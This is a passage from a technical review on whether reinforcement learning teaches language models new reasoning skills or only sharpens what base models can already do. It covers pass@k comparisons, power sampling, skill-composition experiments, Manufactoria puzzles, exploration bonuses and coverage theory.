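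Other teams have found the same crossing. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and drew 512 samples for each of 120 AIME problems. With one attempt per problem, the base model solved 10.3% and the trained model 19.8%. With 128 attempts, they solved 52.5% and 57.1%, and with 256 they were nearly equal, at 61.6% and 61.4%. *Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) similarly reports that GRPO raised pass@1 but lowered pass@8 in assigning hospital cases to diagnosis groups.

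### Lucky guesses and answers that never appear

When k is large, a model can find the right answer by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing would find the right one within 1,024 tries 64% of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had solved 25 such problems, and 24 of them had at least one sound solution. For AIME, they first removed problems that the model could sometimes guess without reasoning. Of the six hard problems they could judge, five had a sound solution. The samples are small, but the result is the same in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. Guessing remains a problem in chess, where a hundred random tries will usually include the right move.

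Showing that a model cannot produce an answer is harder. If 256 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1.2%, at 95% confidence. If training had cut the success rate on the second problem in the example to 0.1%, all 256 attempts would fail 77% of the time, and a tester might wrongly conclude that the model could no longer solve the problem. For the same reason, a trained model that solves a problem its base model failed 256 times may not have learned anything new.

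Taken literally, the claim that the base model could already write the answer is also trivially true. The softmax function gives every token some probability, so plain sampling will eventually produce any answer. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this, and their argument relies on the base model succeeding within a practical number of attempts.

They also tried to test the claim more directly by measuring how probable the base model found the trained model's answers. On two AIME problems, these answers had about the same perplexity as the base model's own more predictable answers. But perplexity is based on the average log-probability per token, so a few unlikely tokens can decide an answer while barely changing its perplexity. Suppose a 1,000-token answer depends on four tokens to which the base model gives a 1% probability each. Those four raise the perplexity by only about 2%, yet the base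 model would choose all of them only once in 100 million attempts.

### Models with a known training mixture

Alibaba has not published the data behind its Qwen models, so outsiders can't check which solutions the data contained. For *Echo Chamber* (2025), Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues avoided this problem by pre-training their own small models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on mixtures of public data. The mixtures included up to three sets of worked solutions, each in a recognisable format. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 use two different styles of code, and OpenMathInstruct2 uses prose. The team then trained the models with reinforcement learning on GSM8K questions and tracked which format they used.

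The models almost always settled on one format, typically within the first pass through the questions, which was also when accuracy rose fastest. In the 150M model trained on all three sets, pass@64 fell slightly by the end, as sharpening predicts. With a stronger KL penalty, the models kept using more than one format, and pass@64 held steady with about the same pass@1.

The format that came to dominate during reinforcement learning was usually the most accurate one, but not always. One small model began with 62% of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% in the TinyGSM style, then switched almost entirely to TinyGSM. Another, pre-trained on twice as much OpenMathInstruct1, began with a similar split but settled on OpenMathInstruct1, even though its TinyGSM solutions were more accurate at the start. It finished worse than the first model. Reinforcement learning can therefore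 amplify a less accurate format, at least in models this small.

This is the most direct evidence that pre-training data shapes what reinforcement learning produces. But Zhao and colleagues also found gains that a change of format doesn't easily explain. Training on GSM8K raised one 1B model from 33.4% to 43.8% on the harder MATH-500. A model whose only worked solutions came from TinyGSM improved from 4.8% to 9.6% on the same test. On AIME problems, pass@64 rose although pass@1 hardly changed. The models with the larger MATH-500 gains had seen similar problems in pre-training, which fits the view that the knowledge was already there, but the rise in pass@64 is harder to explain that way.

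### Similar scores without training

If reinforcement learning only sharpens a model's distribution, a sampling method that does the same should work about as well. Karan and Du (2025) tried this with base models in *Reasoning with Sampling*. They raised the probability of each complete answer to a power α and rescaled the results to add up to 1. At their preferred setting, α = 4, an answer twice as likely as another becomes sixteen times as likely.

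Low temperature has a similar effect one token at a time, but it can favour a different move. Suppose move A has one continuation, giving a two-move sequence with probability 0.4, and move B has three, giving sequences with probability 0.2 each. Ordinary sampling plays B 60% of the time. Lowering the temperature so that the probabilities of the first moves are squared raises that to 69%. Power sampling instead squares the probabilities of the complete sequences. This gives A a weight of 0.16 and B a weight of 3 × 0.04 = 0.12, so A is played 57% of the time. Power sampling therefore favours a step that leads to one highly probable solution over a step that leads to many improbable ones.

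Nobody can list every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate the result. Their program writes a block of text, picks a random point in everything written so far, and rewrites from there. It keeps the new version or the old one according to their relative probabilities. It repeats the rewriting step ten times before moving on to the next block, and never checks whether an answer is correct. Their scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in percent, were as follows.

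| Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

On MATH-500, low temperature alone gives two-thirds of GRPO's gain, and power sampling gives 87%. Power sampling also kept pass@k at large k as high as the base model's, while GRPO did not, but it generates nearly nine times as many tokens. Karan and Du report their largest advantage over GRPO, almost 60 points on HumanEval, for Phi-3.5-mini, a smaller model. That result means little because GRPO had lowered the model's score.

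Power sampling helped much less on harder problems. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B scored 9.6% on the 2024 AIME and 13.8% on the 2025 AIME with power sampling. Always choosing the most likely token gave 16.7% and 13.3%, and reinforcement learning gave about 23% on both. The low scores were partly due to the sampler, since the share of answers that never reached a result rose from 12% to 22%. Even on MATH-500, power sampling closed only 18% to 27% of the gap with reinforcement learning for three models. But Zhang and colleagues measured that gap from a baseline at temperature 0.6, which already provides some of the benefit of sharpening.

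Another limit of power sampling, which no better sampler would remove, is that it favours likely answers whether or not they are right. In the chess position where 70% of players make the losing capture, it would choose the capture even more often, while reinforcement learning would choose the rook move. Defenders of the view can fairly reply that the model already gave the rook move a 30% probability. But reinforcement learning uses the reward to select among the model's answers, so it can promote one that was less likely.

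### Two opening tokens and a few later ones

In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) supplied only the first two tokens of each answer and let the base model write the rest. For Olmo-3-7B, the first token was a full stop with two line breaks and the second was "Okay". Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version trained with reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-14B, the tokens were "Alright" and a comma, and accuracy rose from 72% to 87%, also about the level of the trained version.

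The team chose each opening without using any correct answers. It tried 20 openings that the model was already fairly likely to write and picked the one after which the model's repeated answers agreed most often. Reinforcement learning favoured the same openings, raising the probability of Olmo's from 14% to 65% and of Qwen's from 4% to 58%. After the first two tokens, the base and trained models made similar predictions when given the same text.

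The word "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in Olmo's mid-training data. To test whether this is why the word helps, Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token version of the data and repeated the mid-training. When answers started with "Chicken", the resulting model scored 37.2% on MATH-500, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited data. The experiment shows that the opening word works through its association with worked reasoning, not through its meaning. It also suggests that some of what reinforcement learning brings out of Olmo comes from mid-training, although "Okay" already helped somewhat before that stage.

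The effect varies between models. Wang and colleagues found no useful opening for Llama-3.1-8B. They studied only models that had gone straight from base model to reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues found that forcing Qwen3-4B to start its responses with "Alright" raised its pass@1 on AIME problems from 10.0% to 13.2%, about 35% of the gain from reinforcement learning.

To locate the rest, Zhang and colleagues ran the base and trained models side by side. The base model wrote the answer, but a program substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This happened at about 4% of positions and brought pass@1 to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain. The score was only 14.7% when the program started the answer with "Alright" and used the base model's top choice at such positions. Most of the borrowed tokens the team examined were ordinary words, but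 some turned a conclusion into a check. For instance, "Wait" appeared after a total and was followed by a check for double counting. Forcing the base model to write "Wait" by a fixed rule cut its score to 4.5%, so the word helps only in the right places.

The result partly fits the sharpening view, since the base model wrote 96% of the text. But the trained model had learned which token to choose at particular points, and neither power sampling nor a fixed rule could supply that. The combination also solved 67.5% of the problems in 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone, so the trained model's own pass@256 understates what it learned. Whether the combination beats the base model's 61.6% is unclear, because the confidence interval for the difference includes zero.

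Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, interpret reinforcement learning similarly. They sorted the sentences that reasoning models write into between 5 and 15 types by their role in the reasoning. For each type, they found an adjustment to the base model's internal activity that produces such sentences, and they used the trained model to decide when to apply it. This closed about 76% of the gap between base and trained model on mathematics tests for four models trained with reinforcement learning, but only 11% for four models fine-tuned on another model's reasoning. They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use steps it already knows, while fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers teaches it new ones. However, the adjustments were fitted to the trained model's next tokens, so the base model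 probably got help with more than timing.

### How much GRPO changes a model

In *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, Rajani, Gema and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of OLMo-2-7B-Instruct with GRPO and another with SFT on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, using the same school mathematics questions. GRPO raised the MATH-500 score from 35% to 40%, and three passes of SFT raised it to 42%. Both methods lowered other scores, SFT more than GRPO. GSM8K fell from 80% to 78% after GRPO and to 56% after SFT. The score on a test of following instructions fell substantially with both, from 68% to 47% after GRPO and to 33% after SFT.

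GRPO and SFT differed much more in how far they changed the model's weights. On the paper's scale, GRPO changed them by 0.001 to 0.0014 and SFT by 0.04 to 0.07, roughly 40 to 50 times as much. The model's output probabilities also changed less, and more slowly, under GRPO. Rajani and colleagues take these differences as a preliminary sign that GRPO amplifies existing abilities while SFT replaces them.

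It is weak evidence, because the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was 50 times higher for SFT. That alone could account for most of the difference in the weights. GRPO became unstable at higher rates, so the team could not use the same rate for both. The starting model had also been through reinforcement learning, which may have left less for GRPO to change. And a small change to the weights can have a large effect, as the Thinking Machines experiment with LoRA showed.

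### What a rare success is worth

A high pass@256 is of little use to someone who can't tell which of the 256 answers is right. On the 120 AIME problems that Zhang and colleagues used, at least one of sixteen base-model answers was correct 30% of the time, but the most common of the sixteen was correct only 16.7% of the time. The trained model was correct 19.3% of the time with a single attempt. A chess player gets one move per turn and can't take it back, and if an engine picks the best of a model's many suggestions, the engine is doing much of the playing.

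Yue and colleagues accept this gain, which they call sampling efficiency, but argue that current methods achieve too little of it. On their test problems, the trained models' pass@1 remained more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256, so the trained models were still unreliable at most of what the base model could occasionally do.

Greater reliability can also let a model solve new problems. Suppose a solution takes five steps, and the base model gets each one right 2% of the time. It will complete all five about once in 300 million attempts, too rarely for any realistic test to detect. If training raises each step to 90%, the model will solve the problem 59% of the time. It can now solve a problem that was, for practical purposes, beyond the base model, using only steps the base model already had. This is why experiments that train models to combine existing skills are central to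 the opposing case.

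## The view that reinforcement learning teaches new skills

AlphaZero became better at chess than any human without studying human games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how DeepMind's program started with random parameters and the rules, then played 44 million games against itself. It overtook Stockfish after four hours of training on thousands of processors. In a 100-game match, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. During training, it also began playing each of the twelve most popular human openings on its own.

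AlphaZero had no earlier training to draw on, so it learned everything beyond the rules through practice. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) contrast such programs with the sharpening results for language models, and ask whether those results reflect a limit of reinforcement learning or only the way researchers tested it.

### What AlphaZero had that a language model lacks

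AlphaZero's network takes a position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. Before every training move, the program ran 800 simulations of how the game might continue, guided by the network. Afterwards, training pushed the network's probabilities towards the moves the search had favoured, and its estimate towards the actual result. Leaving out a small penalty on large parameters, the loss for one position was

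(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

where z is the result (1, 0 or −1), v is the network's estimate of it, π(a) is the search's probability for move a, and p(a) is the network's. The second term is the cross-entropy loss from pre-training, with the search in place of a human player. AlphaZero therefore had a teacher for every move, usually a better player than the network alone. GRPO has only a score for the whole answer.

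A language model also has far more outputs to choose from than AlphaZero. AlphaZero's network gives probabilities to 4,672 encoded moves, and the program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero, which usually leaves about thirty moves. A model with a vocabulary of 200,019 tokens, such as MAI-Thinking-1, has about 10^530 possible answers of 100 tokens.

Finally, random choices sometimes earn rewards in chess but almost never do in language. Two players who choose legal moves at random will sometimes reach checkmate, so AlphaZero could start learning from wins and losses immediately. A language model choosing tokens at random would write a particular four-token answer about once in 1.6 × 10²¹ attempts. Pre-training solves this problem by making sensible answers common. AlphaZero is good evidence that learning from rewards isn't inherently limited to what the learner already knew, but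 a language model can benefit only if some of its answers earn rewards.

### Teaching functions first and combinations later

Yuan and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it learned separately. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names, such as func_16, so a model couldn't guess from its name what a function did. One function removes adjacent repeated letters and another removes vowels. Applied in that order, they turn "tihess" into "tihes" and then "ths".

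The first stage taught the functions one at a time. The team showed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the code of a function, asked it to work out the output for a given string, and kept the correct answers. They then deleted the code from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of these examples, so it had to recall what each function did from its name.

In the second stage, the prompts gave only the functions' names, and the model had to apply one function to the output of another. During reinforcement learning, the team rewarded a correct final string and provided no worked examples. They trained the model on combinations of some functions and tested it on combinations of the others, which it had seen only individually.

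After reinforcement learning, the model solved 64% of the new two-function problems. Its success rate also rose from about 5% to about 27% on problems with three functions and from about 1% to about 15% on those with four, although it had never trained on more than two.

A second run used reinforcement learning on single functions only. Accuracy on those rose to about 90%, but stayed below 25% on problems with two functions and near zero with three. If a three-function problem only required three separate steps at 90% accuracy each, this model would have solved 73% of them. Improving accuracy on single functions was not enough, so the model trained on pairs must have learned something about combining functions. On three-function problems, the starting model mostly ignored all but one function or misread how they fitted together. After training on pairs, the model never ignored the combination,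 and its most common mistake was getting a single function wrong.

The results with many attempts per problem also differ from those of Yue and colleagues. The trained model's lead shrank with more attempts on problems with one or two functions, but on five-function problems it grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. Yuan and colleagues conclude that benchmarks full of problems the base model can already solve will hide new skills, because there is little need for training to develop them.

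The skill carried over to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target (for example, 95 + 18 − 14 = 99). The team first fine-tuned a model on the basics of both tasks, then applied reinforcement learning only to the string task. The model's accuracy on Countdown problems with three numbers rose from about 17% to 35%. Reinforcement learning on single string functions raised it only to about 20%. A model that had not learned the basics of Countdown failed completely.

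Rejection fine-tuning, which repeatedly samples answers and trains the model on the correct ones, did much worse with the same two-function problems. It reached 15% with two functions and never passed 2.6% with three. This gap is surprising because Davis and Recht showed that fine-tuning on fresh correct answers closely resembles reinforcement learning. But in this experiment, the model wrote new answers only between rounds of training and learned nothing from its failures. The learning rates also differed by a factor of 20, so the experiment doesn't isolate what made reinforcement learning better.

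Part of the gain may come from reinforcement learning undoing a habit that the first stage taught. Llama had presumably seen a lot of code with nested functions, but the first stage then trained it on 116,000 examples with only one function each, which may have taught it to stop after one step. A useful check would be to prompt the model, before reinforcement learning, to start with the innermost function and work outwards. If that restored most of the missing accuracy, elicitation would explain the result better than learning.

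In *How does RL induce skill composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora raise a related concern, that researchers often confuse combining skills with solving longer problems. They separate the two in Countdown by drawing each solution as a tree of smaller calculations and tracking success for each tree shape.

### Why some models fail to combine skills

Other experiments have found much less. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills often brought accuracy on each above 69%, but in almost all cases the models failed when a problem needed two skills together. Yuan and colleagues reply that this training never rewarded combining skills, and that their own training run on single functions failed in the same way. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) supports them, reporting that training on combined tasks also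 improves the separate skills, while training on the separate skills may not be enough for the combined tasks.

*Select and Improve* (2026) is harder to reconcile with the result of Yuan and colleagues, a tension the paper itself notes. Its problems chain together several small calculations in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts worked well if SFT had included some two-part examples. Without them, it brought no improvement, even though the model could do each part. Ma and Anand reach a similar conclusion in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, using a task where models write programs from 119 basic operations on grids. They find that SFT establishes the ability to combine operations, and that reinforcement learning maintains this ability but doesn't extend it to deeper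 combinations.

The difficulty of the training problems may explain some of the disagreement. Yuan and colleagues began with problems that combined two parts and sampled 16 answers to each. A model whose answers were correct just 5% of the time would still get at least one correct answer in 56% of these groups of 16. *Select and Improve* began with three parts, where a model with no practice at combining may never produce a correct answer to learn from. On this reading, reinforcement learning can turn occasional success at combining into a dependable skill that extends to harder problems, but only when the model already succeeds sometimes.

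Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, studied what such a skill consists of. They pre-trained a small model on chains of elementary symbol replacements, so they knew exactly what it had seen and could check every step it wrote. Then they rewarded only correct final answers. The model first became more reliable at the elementary steps. Later it began to merge several successive or independent steps into a single valid step. It then reused these merged steps on problems that the pre-trained model rarely solved, even with many more attempts.

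Rejection fine-tuning improved the model faster at first but then levelled off, and it produced many invalid shortcuts. The main result also held for Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, in simplifying logic circuits. After GRPO, it found valid compressed solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before. It also applied its merged steps to new variables and to one pattern that training had never required. The merged steps are stronger evidence of a new skill than a higher score would be, because in the small model the researchers could trace each one to the elementary steps it came from.

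### From no successes to nearly all

Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) looked for new abilities by running reinforcement learning for far more steps than usual, a method they call ProRL. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, describe ProRL as expanding what the model could solve on tasks where the base model did poorly, specifically two-dimensional puzzles made of letters. But they point out that such evidence often comes from large, mixed training sets, which makes it hard to see how a model arrived at a new strategy.

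For a cleaner test, they used Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about building factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming language for the factories and wrote new puzzles, so no model could have seen a solution. In one set of puzzles, the factory must accept only robots whose tape contains a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed all 128 attempts at each of the 100 test puzzles in this set. Those 12,800 failures put its average success rate below about one in 4,000, at 95% confidence.

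The model made no progress when rewarded only for programs that passed every test case, as the GRPO formulas predict. Rewarding the share of test cases passed let it learn, but progress stopped after about 100 steps, with almost no complete solutions. Sun and colleagues then used the partial reward as a warm-up and switched back to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 more steps the model solved less than 1% of the puzzles, and then its success rate rose sharply to nearly 100%. They call this grokking, which means sudden improvement after a long period of training with little visible progress.

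Steady learning could produce this jump, even though it looks like a moment of discovery. The model sampled 768 programs at each step, so even a 0.1% success rate would have given it about 350 correct programs to learn from over the 450 steps. As successes become more common, the updates grow and progress speeds up. The overall improvement is more important evidence than the shape of the curve. The model went from less than one success in 4,000 to nearly complete success, which is a new ability by any practical measure, including the one Yue and colleagues use.

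The same warm-up failed on a harder set of Manufactoria puzzles, where the model never wrote a complete solution. Training on other puzzles could replace the warm-up, but only if they were closely related to the target puzzles. Practice at matching colour patterns led to near mastery of the sequence puzzles, while practice at treating the colours as binary digits did not. The two kinds of practice puzzles were about equally hard.

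Sun and colleagues also trained the model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls, using simple cases with one complication each, such as a rotating container or gravity. Afterwards it solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined two complications, compared with almost none before. Its success rate fell as the problems got harder, to only a few per cent at the hardest level tested. It stayed near zero on problems that called for a different kind of solution, such as finding a starting position from which the ball repeats its path forever. *OMEGA* found the same for mathematics. The evidence that reinforcement learning teaches models to combine skills in new ways is therefore much better than the evidence that it teaches them new kinds of idea.

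### Rewarding unusual answers

If a lack of successes limits reinforcement learning, trainers can try to make the model search more widely. After ProRL's gains levelled off, NVIDIA followed it with BroRL, which samples more rollouts for each problem. This makes a problem's rollouts more likely to include both successes and failures. The share of problems that passed the filter for this mix rose from 41% to 62%.

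Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, instead pay the model a bonus for answers unlike its others. They summarise each answer as a vector h, the average of the model's internal activity over the answer's tokens. The reward becomes

r + β hᵀΣ⁻¹h, where Σ = λI + Σⱼ hⱼhⱼᵀ

Here r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, β sets the size of the bonus, I is the identity matrix, λ is a small constant, and the sum runs over all the answers in the group. Suppose seven of eight answers point in the same direction, the eighth is at right angles to them, all have length 1, and λ is 1. The bonus is then β/8 for each of the seven and β/2 for the eighth. Even if all eight answers are wrong, their rewards differ, so the model still gets an update. That update favours variety, but the model can learn which unusual answer was worth trying only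 from a later success.

Trained with the bonus, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct solved as many 2024 AIME problems in 80 attempts as it did in 256 after ordinary GRPO. Its pass rates at large k no longer fell below those of the starting model. This suggests that the loss of variety reported by Yue and colleagues comes from the usual training method and is not inherent to learning from rewards. The result is weaker evidence of new skills, since much of the benefit came from keeping solutions that the starting model could already find.

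### Reinforcement learning before pre-training is finished

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) argue that the order of training stages causes sharpening. They pre-trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them high-quality mathematics, and saved copies along the way. They then applied GRPO directly to these early copies, using problems like those in GSM8K.

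After just 4 billion tokens of pre-training, reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to 18%. Accuracy also rose when the model had 8 or 32 attempts. From 10 billion tokens on, reinforcement learning alone matched the usual sequence of SFT followed by reinforcement learning on single attempts, even though the model never saw a worked solution from the training set. In the usual sequence, SFT raised pass@32 substantially and reinforcement learning then lowered it slightly. Bansal and colleagues suspect that SFT had already shown the model solutions to the same questions, so reinforcement learning could do little more than refine them.

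This is a counterexample to the idea that reinforcement learning always narrows what a model can do, but it doesn't overturn the earlier results. Yue and colleagues often needed tens or hundreds of attempts before the base model caught up, so a test that stops at 32 attempts could end too early to show it. They also saw the base model catch up when Qwen base models had gone straight to reinforcement learning, so a separate SFT stage can't be the whole explanation. Some of Bansal and colleagues' runs on copies between 4 and 10 billion tokens failed to improve, and the reported scores exclude those runs.

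Gains were also smaller on the harder MATH problems. Adding 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics to pre-training increased the gains much more than quadrupling the model's size. Reinforcement learning was a good substitute for SFT with one worked solution per problem, but SFT with about 23 different solutions to each GSM8K-style problem beat it at 8 and 32 attempts.

In a June 2026 experiment, Hugh Zhang gave GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, further training, and it reached 24% on GSM8K. GPT-2's pre-training predates the benchmark, so it can't have memorised the answers during pre-training. But the worked examples in the later training came from a newer model, and they may have passed on reasoning that the newer model learned in its own pre-training. The result shows how far later training can take an old model, but not how much of the gain came from rewards.

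### Coping with changed rules

A model that has learned a skill should be able to use it when the details change. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Llama-3.2-Vision-11B. In a card game, the model had to make 24 from four cards. It trained with jacks, queens and kings all worth 10, and was tested with them worth 11, 12 and 13. In a street navigation task, it trained with compass directions and was tested with "left" and "right". Other tests changed the city or the colour of the cards. After initial SFT, one copy of the model continued with SFT and another switched to reinforcement learning. The scores below are percentages of tasks completed, except in the tests with changed directions, where they are percentages of correct steps.

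| Change in the test | Before | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values (text) | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card values (images) | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Directions (text) | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Directions (images) | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Card colour (images) | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| City (images) | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

Reinforcement learning improved performance in every test, while further SFT reduced it. Much of the contrast comes from the damage done by SFT. With new card values, reinforcement learning added only 3 or 4 points. Its large gains came in the visual tests. In the card game, Chu and colleagues found that the model had become better at recognising the cards, although the reward depended only on its final answer.

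Reinforcement learning failed without the initial SFT, because the checker could not extract anything to reward from the base model's long, rambling answers. It also failed to fix a model that had already had too much SFT. And the advantage may not come from reinforcement learning itself. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) attributes much of the gap to the choice of data and tries to close it by filtering the examples used for SFT.

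### What would count as a new skill

A defender of the sharpening view can accept all these results and still object that the models only recombined skills they already had. Llama could apply each string function before it learned to combine them, and Qwen could write programs before it was trained on Manufactoria. Whether that objection succeeds depends on what counts as "new", which the two sides define differently.

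Yue and colleagues consider an ability new if the trained model solves problems that the base model fails to solve within a practical number of attempts. Yuan and colleagues count new strategies for combining existing abilities if they let the model solve problems it couldn't solve before. Sun and colleagues require a procedure that the model couldn't carry out before, and treat transfer to unfamiliar problems as a separate question. The Manufactoria result clearly meets the first of these standards, and the result on the five-function problems partly meets it. In both cases, the skill builds at least partly on earlier training.

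A new skill can build on abilities the model already had. Every game AlphaZero played consisted of legal moves it knew from the start, but it still had to learn which ones to choose. But a new combination alone doesn't count as a skill, since almost any long answer combines words in a way nobody has before. A reasonable test is whether the model can handle combinations it never practised, to a degree that better performance on the parts alone wouldn't explain. The string experiment passes this test, although its first stage may have suppressed an ability Llama already had.

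In 2026, AI systems found proofs for long-open mathematical problems. They cannot have copied these proofs from their training text, because nobody had written them. This settles one part of the dispute by showing that language models can produce results that are new to mathematics, even though many of the steps in a proof are familiar.

Researchers can't tell from the proofs which stage of training made them possible. Reinforcement learning may have made each step reliable enough for a whole proof to succeed, as in the earlier example of a five-step solution. The two sides would disagree about whether this sharpened the model's existing preferences or taught it to prove the theorem. Pre-training may also have supplied the crucial idea, or a long search with a proof checker may have found it after training. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give the base model the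 same search and checker, then repeat the reinforcement learning from base models with different pre-training.

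## Whether the base model's starting point decides what reinforcement learning adds

Repeating the whole of training from several starting points would cost far too much with the largest models but is affordable with very small ones. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pre-trained models with 100 million parameters on artificial arithmetic problems, varied what each stage contained, and then applied GRPO. They conclude that the two opposing views describe different starting points. Reinforcement learning only sharpens what the model can already do if pre-training has covered that kind of problem well, but it extends what the model can solve if the problems lie a little beyond what pre-training covered. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), already calls a similar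 position the current consensus. If the position is right, a developer could measure a base model and predict what reinforcement learning will add to it.

### Arithmetic problems of known length

Each problem begins as a graph of quantities, some given and others computed from them by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. A program then turns the graph into a story about zoo animals, schools or a film festival. The number of operations sets the difficulty. The program can check every step against the graph, and the team counted a solution as correct only if all the steps and the final answer were right, which largely rules out lucky guesses.

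The team pre-trained the base model on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. It could then solve nearly all such problems within 128 attempts, some with 11 to 14 operations, and almost none with 15 to 20. The team then ran GRPO on about 200,000 problems from one of four ranges, the easiest within the pre-training range and the hardest with 17 to 20 operations.

On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, whichever range the team trained on. Training on 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 on problems of that length and on those with 15 to 20, which were not in the training data. The largest gain was 42 percentage points. Training on 17 to 20 operations produced almost no improvement, because the model rarely earned a reward.

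Zhang, Neubig and Yue conclude from this that reinforcement learning raises pass@128 only if pre-training has covered the problems thinly enough to leave room for improvement and the training problems lie at the model's "edge of competence", where it usually fails but sometimes succeeds.

The GRPO formulas already imply much of the second condition, since a model learns nothing from a group of rollouts without a success. The first condition is partly a ceiling effect, because a model that solves nearly every problem within 128 attempts has little room to improve on that measure, whatever it learns. The first condition also doesn't fully explain the results of Yue and colleagues. Their base model failed about 31% of the test problems even with 256 attempts, yet reinforcement learning didn't raise pass@256. Those remaining problems may have been too hard, but nobody has shown that. The improvement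 on problems with 15 to 20 operations is more informative, because the base model almost never solved them and the training never used them.

The team also varied the share of long problems in pre-training. When a fifth of the problems came from the longest group, reinforcement learning added more than 22 points to pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations. With a larger share, the base model was better and reinforcement learning added less.

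Another experiment tested whether the model could apply a skill learned on one kind of story to another. Pre-training included zoo problems of every length up to 20 operations, but only two-operation school problems. Reinforcement learning then used both kinds equally, at all lengths. When school problems had made up 0% or 0.1% of pre-training, the model did not learn to solve the long ones. At 1%, it learned to solve even those with 20 operations.

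That 1% is still 100 million tokens out of 10 billion. The share needed also depends on what the rare examples contain. In a variant where the school problems in pre-training came in every length, 0.1% was enough for considerable transfer, even when reinforcement learning used only zoo problems.

### Why a lower loss can be a worse start

Coverage, the probability a model gives to correct answers before reinforcement learning, is a more exact way to describe a starting point than "edge of competence". Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define a coverage profile for a model p and a source of good answers q:

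Cov_N = the probability that q(y)/p(y) ≥ N, for an answer y drawn from q

The value is the share of good answers to which the model gives a probability at least N times too low, so a high value is bad, despite the name. In the chess position from earlier, players chose the rook move 30% of the time. If a model gives that move a probability of 0.1%, that is 300 times too low, so the move counts as missing at N = 100 but not at N = 1,000.

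Pre-training minimises the average loss, which can favour a model that is a worse starting point for reinforcement learning. Suppose every prompt has one right answer, and the training text always gives it. Model A gives the right answer a probability of 10% on every prompt. Model B gives it almost 100% on nine prompts out of ten and one in a billion on the tenth. B has the lower average loss, 2.07 against 2.30 for A. With one attempt per prompt, B is right about 90% of the time and A 10%. But with 100 attempts, A almost always finds the right answer, while B still fails on a tenth of the prompts. Reinforcement learning could bring A close to 100%, because A sometimes succeeds on every prompt and can learn from those successes. B would stay at about 90% unless something it learned on other prompts carried over.

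Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that a good coverage profile is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and a checker picks the best. They also explain why next-token prediction tends to produce good coverage without directly optimizing for it. Each training example whose probability the model underestimates by a factor of N adds at least log N to its loss, compared with a model that matches the text. The model with the lowest total loss therefore can't underestimate many examples this badly. In the cases they work through, their bound on the coverage profile hardly depends on answer length, whereas the KL divergence between model and text can grow in proportion to it. In a small experiment on finding paths through graphs, the KL divergence kept falling during training while coverage sometimes got worse. When that happens, the checkpoint with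 the lowest loss would be the wrong one to start reinforcement learning from.

These proofs concern best-of-N sampling, and they assume that good answers occur often enough in the training text and that the model is flexible enough to match that text. The team states that the minimal conditions for reinforcement learning to succeed are still unclear.

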